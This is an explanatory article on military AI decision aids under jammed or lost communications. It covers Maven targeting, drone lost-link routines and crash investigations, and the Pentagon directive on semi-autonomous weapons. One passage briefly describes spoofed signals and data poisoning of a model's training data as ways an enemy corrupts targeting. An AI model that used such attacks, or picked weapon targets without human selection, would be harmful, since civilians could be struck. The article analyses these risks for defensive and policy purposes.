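# Designing military AI decision aids for degraded communications and partial information

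## What is a military decision aid, and what can it lose in combat?

A military decision aid, or decision support system, is software that turns data into assessments, warnings or recommendations for a person who makes the decision. Armed forces have had such software for decades. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which the United States deployed in the 1980s, contained rule-based programs for dealing with incoming aircraft and missiles. The aids of the 2020s take in far more data. One program may draw on drone video, intercepted radio traffic, supply reports and social media at once, and officers from the front line to the capital work from its output.

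Nearly all of that material travels over communications links, and an enemy will attack them. The term "degraded communications" covers links that are cut, jammed, intermittent, slow or low-capacity. US forces use the abbreviation DDIL, for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited. An aid that performs well in a quiet headquarters may have to work with incomplete information in war.

### From a sensor to a commander's decision

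*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a modern decision aid by six functions. The aid takes in data of all kinds, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares its store of knowledge, and exchanges data directly with other military systems.

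A military decision aid might process a frame of drone video that shows a missile launcher half hidden under trees. The drone's data link carries the frame to a ground station. Before 2017, a human analyst had to spot the launcher. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts then typically spent sixteen-hour days watching such feeds. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, whose image-recognition models flagged objects of interest so that analysts knew where to look.

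The launcher is now in a database with the aid's other information about the place. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes what may happen next. Software agents combine intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite pictures of concealed vehicles and posts by civilians who have noticed unusual traffic. The analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians, then picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The aid shows that the one available munition has a larger blast radius and recalculates the civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target will escape against the added danger to people nearby.

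If the commander approves, Maven Smart System, the aid that grew out of Project Maven, can send the target data and the order to fire directly to the Army's artillery control software. AI may thus help with detection, combining sources, ranking, drawing up options and sending the order, but a person still gives the approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, promised in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

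Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not dispute that a human signs, but they object that these aids "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The pace of recent operations gives this objection some weight. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't show how long anyone thought about each target, because many officers share the work and a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) refers to target lists that the military had drawn up beforehand. The New York Times (2026), however, reported that Claude does not directly create targets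 and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

### Advising and acting

A decision aid displays a symbol or a sentence on a screen, which has no physical effect until a person acts on it. An unmanned vehicle, by contrast, moves by itself, and some weapons can choose and attack targets without human help. US policy puts its main safeguards on weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets, and they want it extended to do so.

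The same machine can fall on either side of the boundary. Patriot and Aegis could advise their crews or, if operators switched them into automatic mode, engage incoming missiles and aircraft themselves. Maven also comes close to the boundary because it transmits fire orders automatically, although the process includes human approval.

The distinction matters when communications fail, because an aircraft in flight has to do something when it loses contact with its operator, even if that is only to circle, while an aid can simply stop. But the people who rely on the aid may no longer be able to manage without it, because the staff needed to do its work by hand would not be there. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. They warn that pressure to cut staff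 and time in this way could leave forces less resilient if the aid fails.

### Aids in use and on trial in 2026

Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is by far the most widespread American example. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, Pentagon official Cameron Stanley said at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley also said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven is still best known for targeting, but its newer uses include logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

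Thunderforge is a decision aid for planners. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025, with Anduril supplying its Lattice data software and Microsoft a language model. Its customers are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to Defense One (2025), it is meant to help with campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment, using simulations and wargames to test plans.

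How well it works is less clear. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for a company eBook, promises a 36 per cent cut in "strategic and operational planning time". *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary that also promotes the eBook, attributes the figure to independent tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and applies it only to mission analysis, which is one stage of planning. The tests reportedly found output as good as or better than that of control groups. This is encouraging for mission analysis but provides no evidence about planning with the network down.

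Other American projects are at an earlier stage. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the Army's experiments at Fort Irwin, California, with an AI planning aid called COA-GPT. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's foreign examples are Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that American systems are still mostly narrow tools that help people process data. It credits them with faster and larger air strikes in Iran, but not with any strategic success there.

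### Three breaks in communication

"Losing communications" can mean three different things, and any of them can happen without the others.

A machine can lose contact with its operator. When jamming cuts the control link to a surveillance drone, for example, the drone keeps flying on instructions loaded before take-off. Engineers call this state a lost link.

A commander can lose contact with higher command. Suppose an air-defence battery can no longer reach its headquarters by radio. Its radar and software still work and its crew is at its post, but the crew has no one to ask. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes to China a strategy of disrupting American decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range strikes, to which large central staffs are vulnerable.

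An aid can lose its data or the computers that process that data. Stanley testified that early in Epic Fury, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. He mentioned no resulting failure of military software, but a headquarters whose aid runs in a distant data centre could lose the aid this way even if its radios still work.

Each break needs a different remedy. The drone needs to behave sensibly on its own, and the battery commander needs authority that a superior gave in advance. For the aid, the Pentagon's answer is to move computers closer to the front. Stanley described a plan for mobile "data centers in a box", each drawing up to one megawatt, that would analyse drone footage and signals even in units with no connection. U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes a similar approach in the Army's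 new command network, whose software joins computers in the field with those in remote data centres. A local computer can keep an aid running after the link drops, but the data it received from elsewhere will grow out of date.

### Four faults in the data

A decision aid may lack data it needs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco imagine an aid that must schedule an attack with four cruise missiles. It finds two suitable aircraft and two free pilots, but the pilots' weapon qualifications are in the squadron's own files, so somebody has to ask the squadron for them, which is impossible when the communication links are down.

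Data may be late, meaning that it was once true but no longer is. On the first morning of Epic Fury, a Tomahawk missile struck a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security puts the dead at 165 or more, and reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to stale intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data showed the building as part of a military base. According to Senator Kaine's office, press reports have revealed that an analyst questioned that assessment as early as 2019. The New York Times reported that investigators also looked into whether AI was to blame. On the preliminary finding, the fault lay in the data, which could cause this damage without any communications link failing.

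Data may be corrupted, here meaning altered by accident. For example, a clerk copying a grid reference between systems might swap two digits and record the target in the wrong place. A poor link can do comparable harm by forcing a drone to send low-resolution images. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that an image classifier trained on sharp images may perform badly on blurred ones.

Finally, an enemy may have planted the data. For example, a transmitter in an empty field can imitate the radar of an anti-aircraft battery, so that the aid lists a battery there. Rosen and Anderson-Samways name such spoofed signals as a likely cause of misidentified targets. They also describe data poisoning, a slower method in which the enemy tampers with a model's training data so that the error is in place before the fighting starts.

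These faults look different to the person at the screen. Missing data is visible if the designers chose to show the gap. An old record looks like a new one unless it carries a date that somebody reads, and a competent enemy will make planted data agree with the aid's other data. A separate CSET report adds that some questions, such as what the enemy will do next, have no certain answer even with better links and complete data.

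### The case for expecting bad links

Daniels (2026), in the Atlantic Council report *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, argues that the US military should presume poor or nonexistent connectivity in most future operations. Daniels expects adversaries to use jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons to cut American forces off from their networks. AI could help those forces keep fighting, with vehicles that continue tracking a target after losing contact with their operator and decision aids that piece together incomplete information. But Daniels finds that the technology is advancing faster than the rules on authority, the testing and the training that would let troops trust it. The report recommends testing models under battlefield conditions they were not trained on.

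Leidos, Primer AI, Latent AI and Edge Case supported the report. Leidos is a large defence contractor, and Latent AI sells software for running models on small devices far from a data centre, so some of the money came from firms that would gain if the Pentagon took the report's advice. The Atlantic Council states that its donors must leave it in control of the content, and that Daniels alone is responsible for the conclusions.

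The war with Iran is weak support for the word "most". In Stanley's account, Maven gave everyone from forward operators to the president the same picture, with hundreds of users working in it at once, which describes a force with a working network. China, though, has far greater means of attacking one. The enemy also chooses when to jam, and will tend to choose the moment when the link matters most, so even a network that works on 95 days out of 100 may be down on the day of the attack. That is a better argument for Daniels's presumption than any count of past operations. The presumption has drawbacks, since a unit that has to manage alone must carry its own computers and will often decide on older data.

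### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

Designers of systems for such conditions must decide in advance what a system does when it breaks or loses contact. A fail-safe system withholds force, while a fail-deadly system releases it. Lorry parking brakes are fail-safe because air pressure holds them off, so a serious leak stops the lorry. A burglar alarm that sounds when its cable is cut works like a fail-deadly system, though it is harmless. It can deter intruders who know about it, since they gain nothing by cutting the cable, but accidental damage to the cable also sets it off.

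Both terms fit machines that act better than they fit aids that advise. An aid that loses its data doesn't fire anything, but it may leave its last recommendation on the screen, displayed just as it was an hour earlier, and a crew may fire because of it. If the designers make the screen go blank instead, a crew under missile attack loses its warnings along with the bad advice.

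## What does an unmanned aircraft do when its control link fails?

An unmanned aircraft that loses its link follows stored instructions, which are hard to write partly because the aircraft has two links and either can fail alone. The command link, or uplink, carries orders to the aircraft, and the return link carries video and instrument readings back. In March 2016 an American crew that could no longer see its aircraft's readings wrongly assumed that the aircraft could no longer receive orders either. The aircraft was still under their control when it flew into the ground.

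### The standard routine

Most lost-link routines follow the same order. When the aircraft's computer detects that commands have stopped arriving, it starts a timer so that short dropouts, which are common, don't interrupt the mission. When the timer runs out, the aircraft flies to a stored point and circles there while its radio keeps trying to reconnect. If that fails, the aircraft lands, keeps circling or deliberately ends the flight. These routines cover only the flying; weapons policy determines whether an armed aircraft may still use its weapons.

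The RQ-7B Shadow is a small American reconnaissance aircraft. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a set of instructions for its flights in American airspace that apparently dates from 2010 or soon after, sets the timer at 15 seconds. When the timer runs out, the Shadow flies straight to its "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" and circles at 2,000 feet above the ground, or at its mission altitude if that is lower. After an hour without a link, the flight termination system stops the engine and opens a parachute. That system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet, which probably explains the limit on the holding altitude. The crew enters the whole procedure into the mission plan before launch.

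Ending a flight by parachute brings the aircraft down at a place someone chose in advance, rather than wherever it runs out of fuel. The hour of waiting gives the crew time to repair a radio. Over enemy territory, it would also give the enemy an hour to shoot at the circling aircraft, so the peacetime numbers don't apply in war.

Lost-link routines differ between aircraft. Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, simulated three that crews were then using: turn for home one minute after the link fails, turn for home after eight minutes, or continue on the planned route. Twelve retired air traffic controllers each handled a busy sector of Southern California airspace containing one drone. The researchers had expected sudden turns to cause trouble, but they found no significant effect on safety, efficiency or workload. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect,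 because it had so few participants and averaged fewer than one breach of the separation minimum per run. The simulated drone also followed its routine every time, which real drones have not always done.

A stored plan can go out of date during the flight if, for example, a storm moves across the route or a truck stops on the runway. *UAS Concept of Operations and Vehicle Technologies Demonstration*, by Swieringa, Young and colleagues, describes NASA-sponsored flights in New York State in 2018 that tested a way to handle this problem. The team used a light aircraft that could fly with or without a pilot, and kept a safety pilot aboard. When the team cut the link, the aircraft flew to a holding point and announced its position and intentions over the radio in a synthesised voice. In one run, the link came back during the hold and the aircraft resumed its descent. In another, the link stayed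 down, so the aircraft circled for nine minutes and then headed for the runway.

The team then added software to recognise a spoken order from the control tower to break off the landing. It worked in one attempt out of three. Background noise and variations in controllers' wording make such orders hard to recognise. The team also pointed out that an impostor could transmit them. A civil airport would have to manage that security risk, but in war an enemy could use it to steer a military aircraft that accepted spoken orders from any nearby radio.

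### Why the safe action changes during a flight

Fifteen seconds without commands hardly matters when a Shadow is at 2,000 feet, but an aircraft on a runway at 78 knots, the lift-off speed that Air & Space Forces Magazine gives for one MQ-9 Reaper, covers about 600 metres in that time. The Reaper is a large armed drone that a pilot and a sensor operator control from the ground. On 24 September 2020, one was slowing down after landing at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait when a different crew tried to launch another Reaper on the same radio frequency. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, the landing aircraft lost its uplink, turned left uncontrollably and ran off the runway, suffering catastrophic damage.

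Reapers therefore have a separate routine, the "high-speed lost-link logic", for take-off and landing. The aircraft goes to full power and climbs on a preset heading, usually the line of the runway. At a preset altitude it begins its ordinary emergency plan. Climbing takes the aircraft away from people and buildings and allows more time to reconnect.

The same action would make no sense for an aircraft that is still parked. Under the Shadow procedures, a crew that loses radio communications before launch stops the launch and leaves the aircraft where it is. After landing, an aircraft that stops may block the runway until someone tows it away. Swieringa and colleagues tested sensors that could find the runway exit and detect a truck beyond it, though a human pilot did the taxiing. No single action is safe for an aircraft at every stage from take-off to parking, whereas a weapon can fail safe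 by withholding force.

### Kanoya, 22 August 2023

A Reaper was returning to Kanoya Air Base in Japan after a mission. The pilot had planned an automatic landing but took manual control because the aircraft was too high on its approach. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash gives the times, which are shown here in UTC.

| Time | Command link | Pilot's throttle lever | Aircraft |
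|---|---|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | Working | Moves to idle | Touches down and slows |
| 02:02:14 | Lost | Idle | Goes to full power by itself |
| 02:02:23 | Lost | Idle | Lifts off |
| 02:02:29 | Back | Idle | Engine drops to idle |
| 02:02:33 | Working | Idle | Stalls at the top of its climb |
| 02:02:40 | Working | Moves to full | Falling; pilot commands a steep climb |
| 02:02:44 | Working | Full | Hits the runway |

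The high-speed routine worked, but the rule for ending it caused the trouble. When the uplink returns, the Reaper's computer cancels all lost-link logic at once. An aircraft that was under manual control before the failure goes back to manual control, using the current settings of the pilot's controls. The lever was at idle because that had been the correct setting 15 seconds earlier. The engine lost power just after take-off, the wings lost lift, and the pilot made the stall worse by pulling up steeply 11 seconds after the link returned. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost an aircraft worth $21.5 million.

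Reaper crews had a standard precaution against this. They could push the throttle forward to match the aircraft, or switch off the ground data terminal, the antenna unit that connects the control station to the aircraft, so that the link could not return at a bad moment. This crew did neither, although the pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper and the cockpit transcript shows that the pilot knew about switching off the terminal. The investigating officer named two causes, the loss of the link and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around procedure.

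A loud beep, a red message and a switch of the camera from daylight to infrared had warned the crew. The recordings suggest that they saw the aircraft going around but did not realise that the lost-link logic was flying it. They had experienced link problems every day of the deployment, which may have made the beep easy to ignore. The manufacturer, General Atomics, later found a damaged antenna cable, a poor fibre-optic connection and a misaligned ground terminal. It could not determine how the link had come back.

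The verdict on the crew is fair by the procedures of the day, but those procedures required two people to recognise an unusual state and correct a lever within 15 seconds, during a landing, to keep the software from applying the wrong power setting. The ground station was sending "idle" to an aircraft at full power and barely off the ground, and nothing in the system checked for that conflict before changing the setting. If the pilot had been making the automatic landing originally planned, the returning link would not have restored manual control.

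### An aircraft flown blind, 8 March 2016

The MQ-1B Predator was an older, smaller armed drone with the same two-person arrangement. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) describes the crash of one on a combat support mission in US Central Command's region. The pilot had 74 hours on the type, and an instructor had joined the crew unannounced. While discussing climb speeds with the instructor, the pilot and sensor operator forgot to update a waypoint in the emergency plan, and the aircraft flew past it.

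At about 14:54 UTC, just as the pilot tried to correct the waypoint, the pilot's workstation froze and both links dropped. The crew had one checklist for a frozen workstation and another for a lost link, but neither covered both. They started with the lost-link checklist, but they could not do its first step, disabling the command link, from the frozen workstation. At about 15:06 they moved control to the sensor operator's workstation. The lever there had been controlling the camera's zoom and was all the way back. When it became the throttle, that position meant idle.

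For five to seven seconds both links worked, and the screen showed the aircraft heading south on its emergency plan, as the crew wanted. Then the crew lost the picture again because a satellite ground station had muted the signal. Muting cuts the command link, which forces the aircraft onto its emergency plan. The instructor learned of the muting by telephone and asked the station to unmute. The command link came back but the return link did not, probably because the second workstation had the wrong encryption keys.

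The aircraft had turned back to the north-west, on the heading the crew had set before the trouble began, but the crew had no readings and believed it was still on its way home. The autopilot was also set to hold a fixed airspeed, and with the engine idling it could do that only by descending. The aircraft dropped below radar coverage at 15:14 and probably hit the ground about seven minutes later. The aircraft and its munitions had cost $4.2 million.

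Unmuting was the fatal step, although almost anyone troubleshooting a dead link would have wanted to do it. The board found that the crew had no reasonably discernible sign that commands were still reaching the aircraft. It also blamed the checklists and the confusion caused by the instructor's presence. The pilot thought the instructor had taken charge, while the instructor thought the pilot was in full control. The board did not count the loss of the return link as a significant factor, because it happened so often.

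### When the stored plan is wrong

In the March accident, the emergency plan worked until the crew unknowingly overrode it, but two months earlier, on 7 January 2016, another Predator had crashed because of its own plan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), the flight computer's memory began to fail and the crew received a burst of warnings they had never seen before. The aircraft automatically loaded its emergency plan after the fault had begun, so the plan was probably corrupt from the start. The computer then reset, the command link dropped, and the aircraft began descending towards a waypoint that nobody had chosen.

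The crew tried changing the throttle, speed and altitude settings, without effect. They then cut the command link, as the checklist required. This normally switches an aircraft to its emergency plan, but here the problem was probably that the plan itself was corrupted. The board concluded that nobody could have saved the aircraft. Since the Air Force never recovered the wreck, the account of the corrupted plan rests on the manufacturer's analysis of the data and is likely but not established. Keeping a second copy of the plan in separate memory, and checking it for errors before use, might protect against this kind of fault.

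An aircraft can also fail to carry out a sound lost-link plan. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it was programmed to return to base but flew more than 30 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, restricted the helicopter's operations and wrote a fix. American wildfire agencies call such a case a "flyaway", which the National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Aviation Mishap Response Plan Insert* defines as a lost link in which the stored procedure is missing or the aircraft does not carry it out.

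Most stored plans also work only if the aircraft can determine its position. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash* reports a 2013 accident in which satellite and inertial navigation both failed and the autopilot received invalid data about the aircraft's orientation. The crew then lost the link while turning the aircraft around. In a manual from the drone company DroneUp, the instruction for losing both satellite navigation and the link is to land immediately. The aircraft drifts with the wind as it descends because it cannot hold its position.

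That may be acceptable for a small delivery drone with a parachute, but it is a poor response for a heavy military aircraft, or for any aircraft over a town. An enemy has good reason to cause this combination of failures, because it can jam the radio signals that both control links and satellite navigation depend on. Investigators traced the accidents described here to faulty equipment, software or crews, and did not mention jamming. In war, aircraft would face jamming in addition to these same weaknesses.

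### Handing control back

Kanoya and the March 2016 crash both involved a failed link and a lever that suddenly changed function while it was still positioned correctly for its earlier task. That task was braking after a landing at Kanoya and zooming a camera in the Predator.

Control problems can also arise between two crews. An RQ-4, a large surveillance drone, crashed on 6 August 2021 nearly seven miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, investigators found that a workstation had locked up and that a pilot at another control station had been slow to cut that station's link to the aircraft. The pilot and instructor landing it also failed to notice that it was 4,000 feet too high as it began its final approach.

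Cutting the link, one of the remedies that the Kanoya crew neglected, protects an aircraft from bad commands but also leaves the crew unable to send corrective ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a 2021 take-off accident in which a warning message appeared while a Reaper was accelerating down the runway. The sensor operator called for the crew to abort, unaware that the aircraft had already reached lift-off speed. As it left the ground, the pilot ordered "Kill the GDT", meaning the ground data terminal. The aircraft never rose above 18 feet. It slammed back onto the runway and veered off to the left, and its landing gear collapsed.

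A better design would keep the aircraft on autopilot when the link returns until the pilot deliberately takes over. It could also block the handover, with a clear message, while the lever setting does not match the engine's state. The Reaper already does this in part, since it stays under automatic control if it was flying automatically when the link failed.

Any such delay could be dangerous if the autopilot is following a corrupt plan towards the ground, as in January 2016, because a crew that regains its link then needs control immediately. An override button would allow for that, but only if the crew can tell whether it needs to take control at once.

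The March 2016 crash raises the question of whether an aircraft should accept commands from a crew that is not receiving its readings. The ground station could acknowledge the readings it receives, and the aircraft could treat a long run of missing acknowledgements as a lost link. That Predator would then have stayed on its emergency plan. But return links fail so often that a strict rule would keep sending healthy aircraft home. A simpler change would be to show the crew the status of each link separately, with the command link marked "unknown" when the return link is down. This would have prompted the crew to doubt the assumption that misled them.

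### Computing the best response

Every routine so far is a fixed rule, with a timer and a destination chosen in advance. Kim, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) computed the response instead in *Optimal Lost-Link Policies for Unmanned Aircraft*. Their simulated drone watches a wildfire in airspace shared with crewed aircraft. When the link fails, the drone can earn a reward by continuing its surveillance, but doing so risks a malfunction or a collision. The model also allows for the link to return and for the pilot to make mistakes when it does.

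Problems of this type have a standard form. A state describes the situation, such as the positions of the aircraft and whether the link is working. An action is a choice open to the drone, such as carrying on or leaving. Each outcome has a reward, such as a large negative number for a collision, and each action has probabilities for what happens next, including the chance of reconnection. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

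A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how reconnection changes the answer. Once a minute the drone chooses between going home, which scores zero, and watching the fire for another minute, which earns *r* points. If it stays, it has a probability *p* of crashing, at a cost of *C* points, and a probability *q* of regaining its link, which is worth *R* points. If neither happens, it faces the same choice a minute later. Staying is the better choice when

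*r* + *qR* > *pC*

Suppose that *r* is 1, *R* is 20 and *C* is 10,000. If the link cannot come back, *q* is zero, and the drone should leave as soon as the risk of a crash exceeds 1 in 10,000 per minute. If there is a 10 per cent chance of reconnection each minute, the left-hand side rises from 1 to 3, and the drone should stay until the risk exceeds 3 in 10,000 per minute.

Human error affects *R*. Reconnection is worth less if the pilot who regains control is likely to be confused or to have the wrong settings. At Kanoya, reconnection had negative value because the aircraft would probably have climbed away safely if the link had stayed down. A model that assumes every reconnection saves the aircraft will therefore keep drones waiting near danger too long.

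Kim and colleagues estimated the value of policies by Monte Carlo simulation, running the scenario many times with random events and averaging the results. Because disasters are rare, few ordinary runs contain them and the average converges slowly. Multilevel splitting copies the runs that come close to disaster and continues each copy separately. In the wildfire simulation, this made the estimate converge 25 per cent faster, which saves computation but does not make the drone safer. The result also depends on the rewards, since somebody has to decide how many minutes of fire footage are worth a small chance of killing a pilot. In war, the enemy can also change the probabilities on purpose.

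Later work has addressed the possibility that the drone is wrong about its own condition. Sharma, Kraske and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of risk-aware MDP and POMDP contingency management autonomy for UAS*, computed policies for motor failure and battery degradation that choose between continuing, making an emergency landing and terminating the flight. Because failure indicators can themselves be wrong, they also considered a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the drone cannot observe its true state directly. The computer instead assigns a probability to each possible state and chooses the action with the best expected outcome across all of them. The Predator crew of March 2016 faced a similar problem, because their blank display was consistent both with an aircraft that was not responding to commands and with one that was still following them,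 and they considered only the first possibility.

A computed policy is harder to inspect than a fixed rule such as "wait 15 seconds, then go to this point", and engineers would need to check that it never selects a forbidden action. Crews also need to predict what their aircraft will do. An air traffic controller can't clear the airspace around a point that an algorithm chose a moment ago, as they could around a published holding point. For this reason, Swieringa and colleagues had their aircraft announce each route change by radio, which a military aircraft in hostile airspace could hardly do.

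### Current practice and groups of drones

The Kanoya investigation ran until May 2025, so its account of American practice is fairly recent. According to the investigation, the standard procedure for all Reaper launch and landing crews is to match the throttle or switch off the ground terminal, and crews review this in the briefing before every departure and arrival. The Kanoya crew had the same procedure and briefings, which suggests that preventing a repeat of the accident still depends mainly on crews remembering the procedure.

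Less is public about how groups of military drones handle a lost link. A basic requirement is that the drones not cause the failure themselves, as the two Reapers in Kuwait did by sharing a frequency. CAP Drone Wiki's *Lost Link*, a checklist for crews of small drones, calls for 50 megahertz of separation between certain models when they fly near each other. This is simple with three drones, but a hundred would soon use up the available frequencies. Separation also offers no protection against a jammer that covers the whole band.

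A jammer of that kind would cut every link in a group at about the same moment. If ten aircraft used the Shadow's rule unchanged, their timers would run out together and all ten would head for the same point at the same height. The planner can give each aircraft its own holding point and altitude, but that takes up more airspace, and the plan may be out of date by the time the aircraft need it. The aircraft could instead coordinate their spacing by radio, if a channel still works.

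Reconnection could be even harder. Swieringa and colleagues excluded the case of one pilot controlling several aircraft from their plan. At Kanoya, two people had 15 seconds to match one lever to one engine. If ten drones reconnected at once, one operator would have ten sets of controls to match. This is a strong reason to keep each drone on autopilot until the operator asks to take control of it.

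## May a weapon select and attack targets after losing contact with its operator?

Under American policy, an armed drone that loses contact with its operator may finish attacking a target the operator has already chosen. It may choose its own target only if it is an autonomous weapon, and most of those need approval from three senior officials. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The rewrite dropped the 2012 version's clause about lost links, and two detailed reviews of the new text did not mention the change.

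### The lost-link clause of 2012

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Paragraph 4.c.(1) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not choose and attack anything that an authorised human operator had not previously selected.

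The clause therefore covered an armed Reaper, but not a missile on a crewed fighter or an autonomous weapon on any platform.

The clause was also weaker than it looks, because with special approval the Pentagon could still have built a drone that picked its own targets when jammed. The clause was part of a list of weapons that could go through ordinary procurement. Anything outside the list needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

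"Previously selected" can mean more than one vehicle, because an operator may select a "specific target group". The 2012 policy section used that phrase without explaining it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. An operator who tells a drone to attack four particular tanks has selected a target group, but an order to attack any tank in the valley leaves the selection to the drone. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this the most significant clarification in the new text because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is.

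An operator can choose the target well before the strike. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, although nobody controls them after launch, as long as crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the chosen target. Losing contact therefore matters less under this policy than whether a person chose the target beforehand.

### What the 2023 text changed

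An amendment in 2017 left the clause alone. The Department of Defense described its changes that year as administrative. The 2023 rewrite went further.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not attack unselected targets | No separate clause |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that skip senior review | Those that satisfy the policy containing the lost-link clause | Those with no mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system" |
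| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to the limits | Stop, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Stop, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Those protecting crewed sites and platforms | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
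| Urgent waiver of senior review | Three officials request it together | Any one of four officials may request it |

The 2023 definitions keep much of the old clause's effect. A drone built to start choosing targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review. But a tester could check the 2012 clause by cutting the link and watching what the drone did, whereas the 2023 test depends on what the designers intended. If a tracking program jumps by mistake from the chosen lorry to a similar one, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous under the definitions. The 2023 text treats the mistake as a failure, and designers must reduce the risk of such failures to "acceptable levels".

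The change from "seek" to "obtain" has the opposite effect. A weapon with a dead radio can seek instructions, get no reply and arguably continue, but it cannot obtain them, so it has to stop. The drafters may not have meant anything by the new verb. Scharre annotated the 2023 text paragraph by paragraph but promised comments only on the most significant changes, and he mentions neither the verb nor the missing clause. The review by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, doesn't mention them either.

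### One drone, three moments

A semi-autonomous armed drone might be searching a valley for a missile launcher. Its mission ends at noon, and it must not attack anything outside the valley.

If the link fails before the operator has picked a target, the drone is not allowed to attack, even if its software has found the launcher and reports 99 per cent confidence. It may keep tracking and identifying possible targets, because the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do both. It then follows its stored lost-link plan, which might send it home.

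The link may instead fail while the operator is selecting the launcher. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", so a launcher that the operator was only watching has not been selected. If the order never reached the drone, the drone has no selected target and is not permitted to attack. If the order arrived and only the acknowledgement was lost, the drone is permitted to attack, but the operator doesn't know that it will. The operator might send a second weapon, or assume that the attack has failed and let friendly troops move towards the launcher. The Predator crew made a similar mistake in March 2016 when they assumed that their commands were not getting through.

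A designer could prevent this by having the drone wait for a final confirmation after it acknowledges the order. Jamming would often block the confirmation, and the drone would then abandon attacks the operator wanted. The directive does not settle which error is worse.

If the link fails after the operator has selected a launcher, the drone may complete the attack, but only before noon and inside the valley. If the launcher drives out of the valley, the drone must break off because it can't get new instructions. If the launcher disappears under trees and an identical one comes out on the far side, the drone must not attack the second one, because the operator chose a particular launcher, not a type of launcher.

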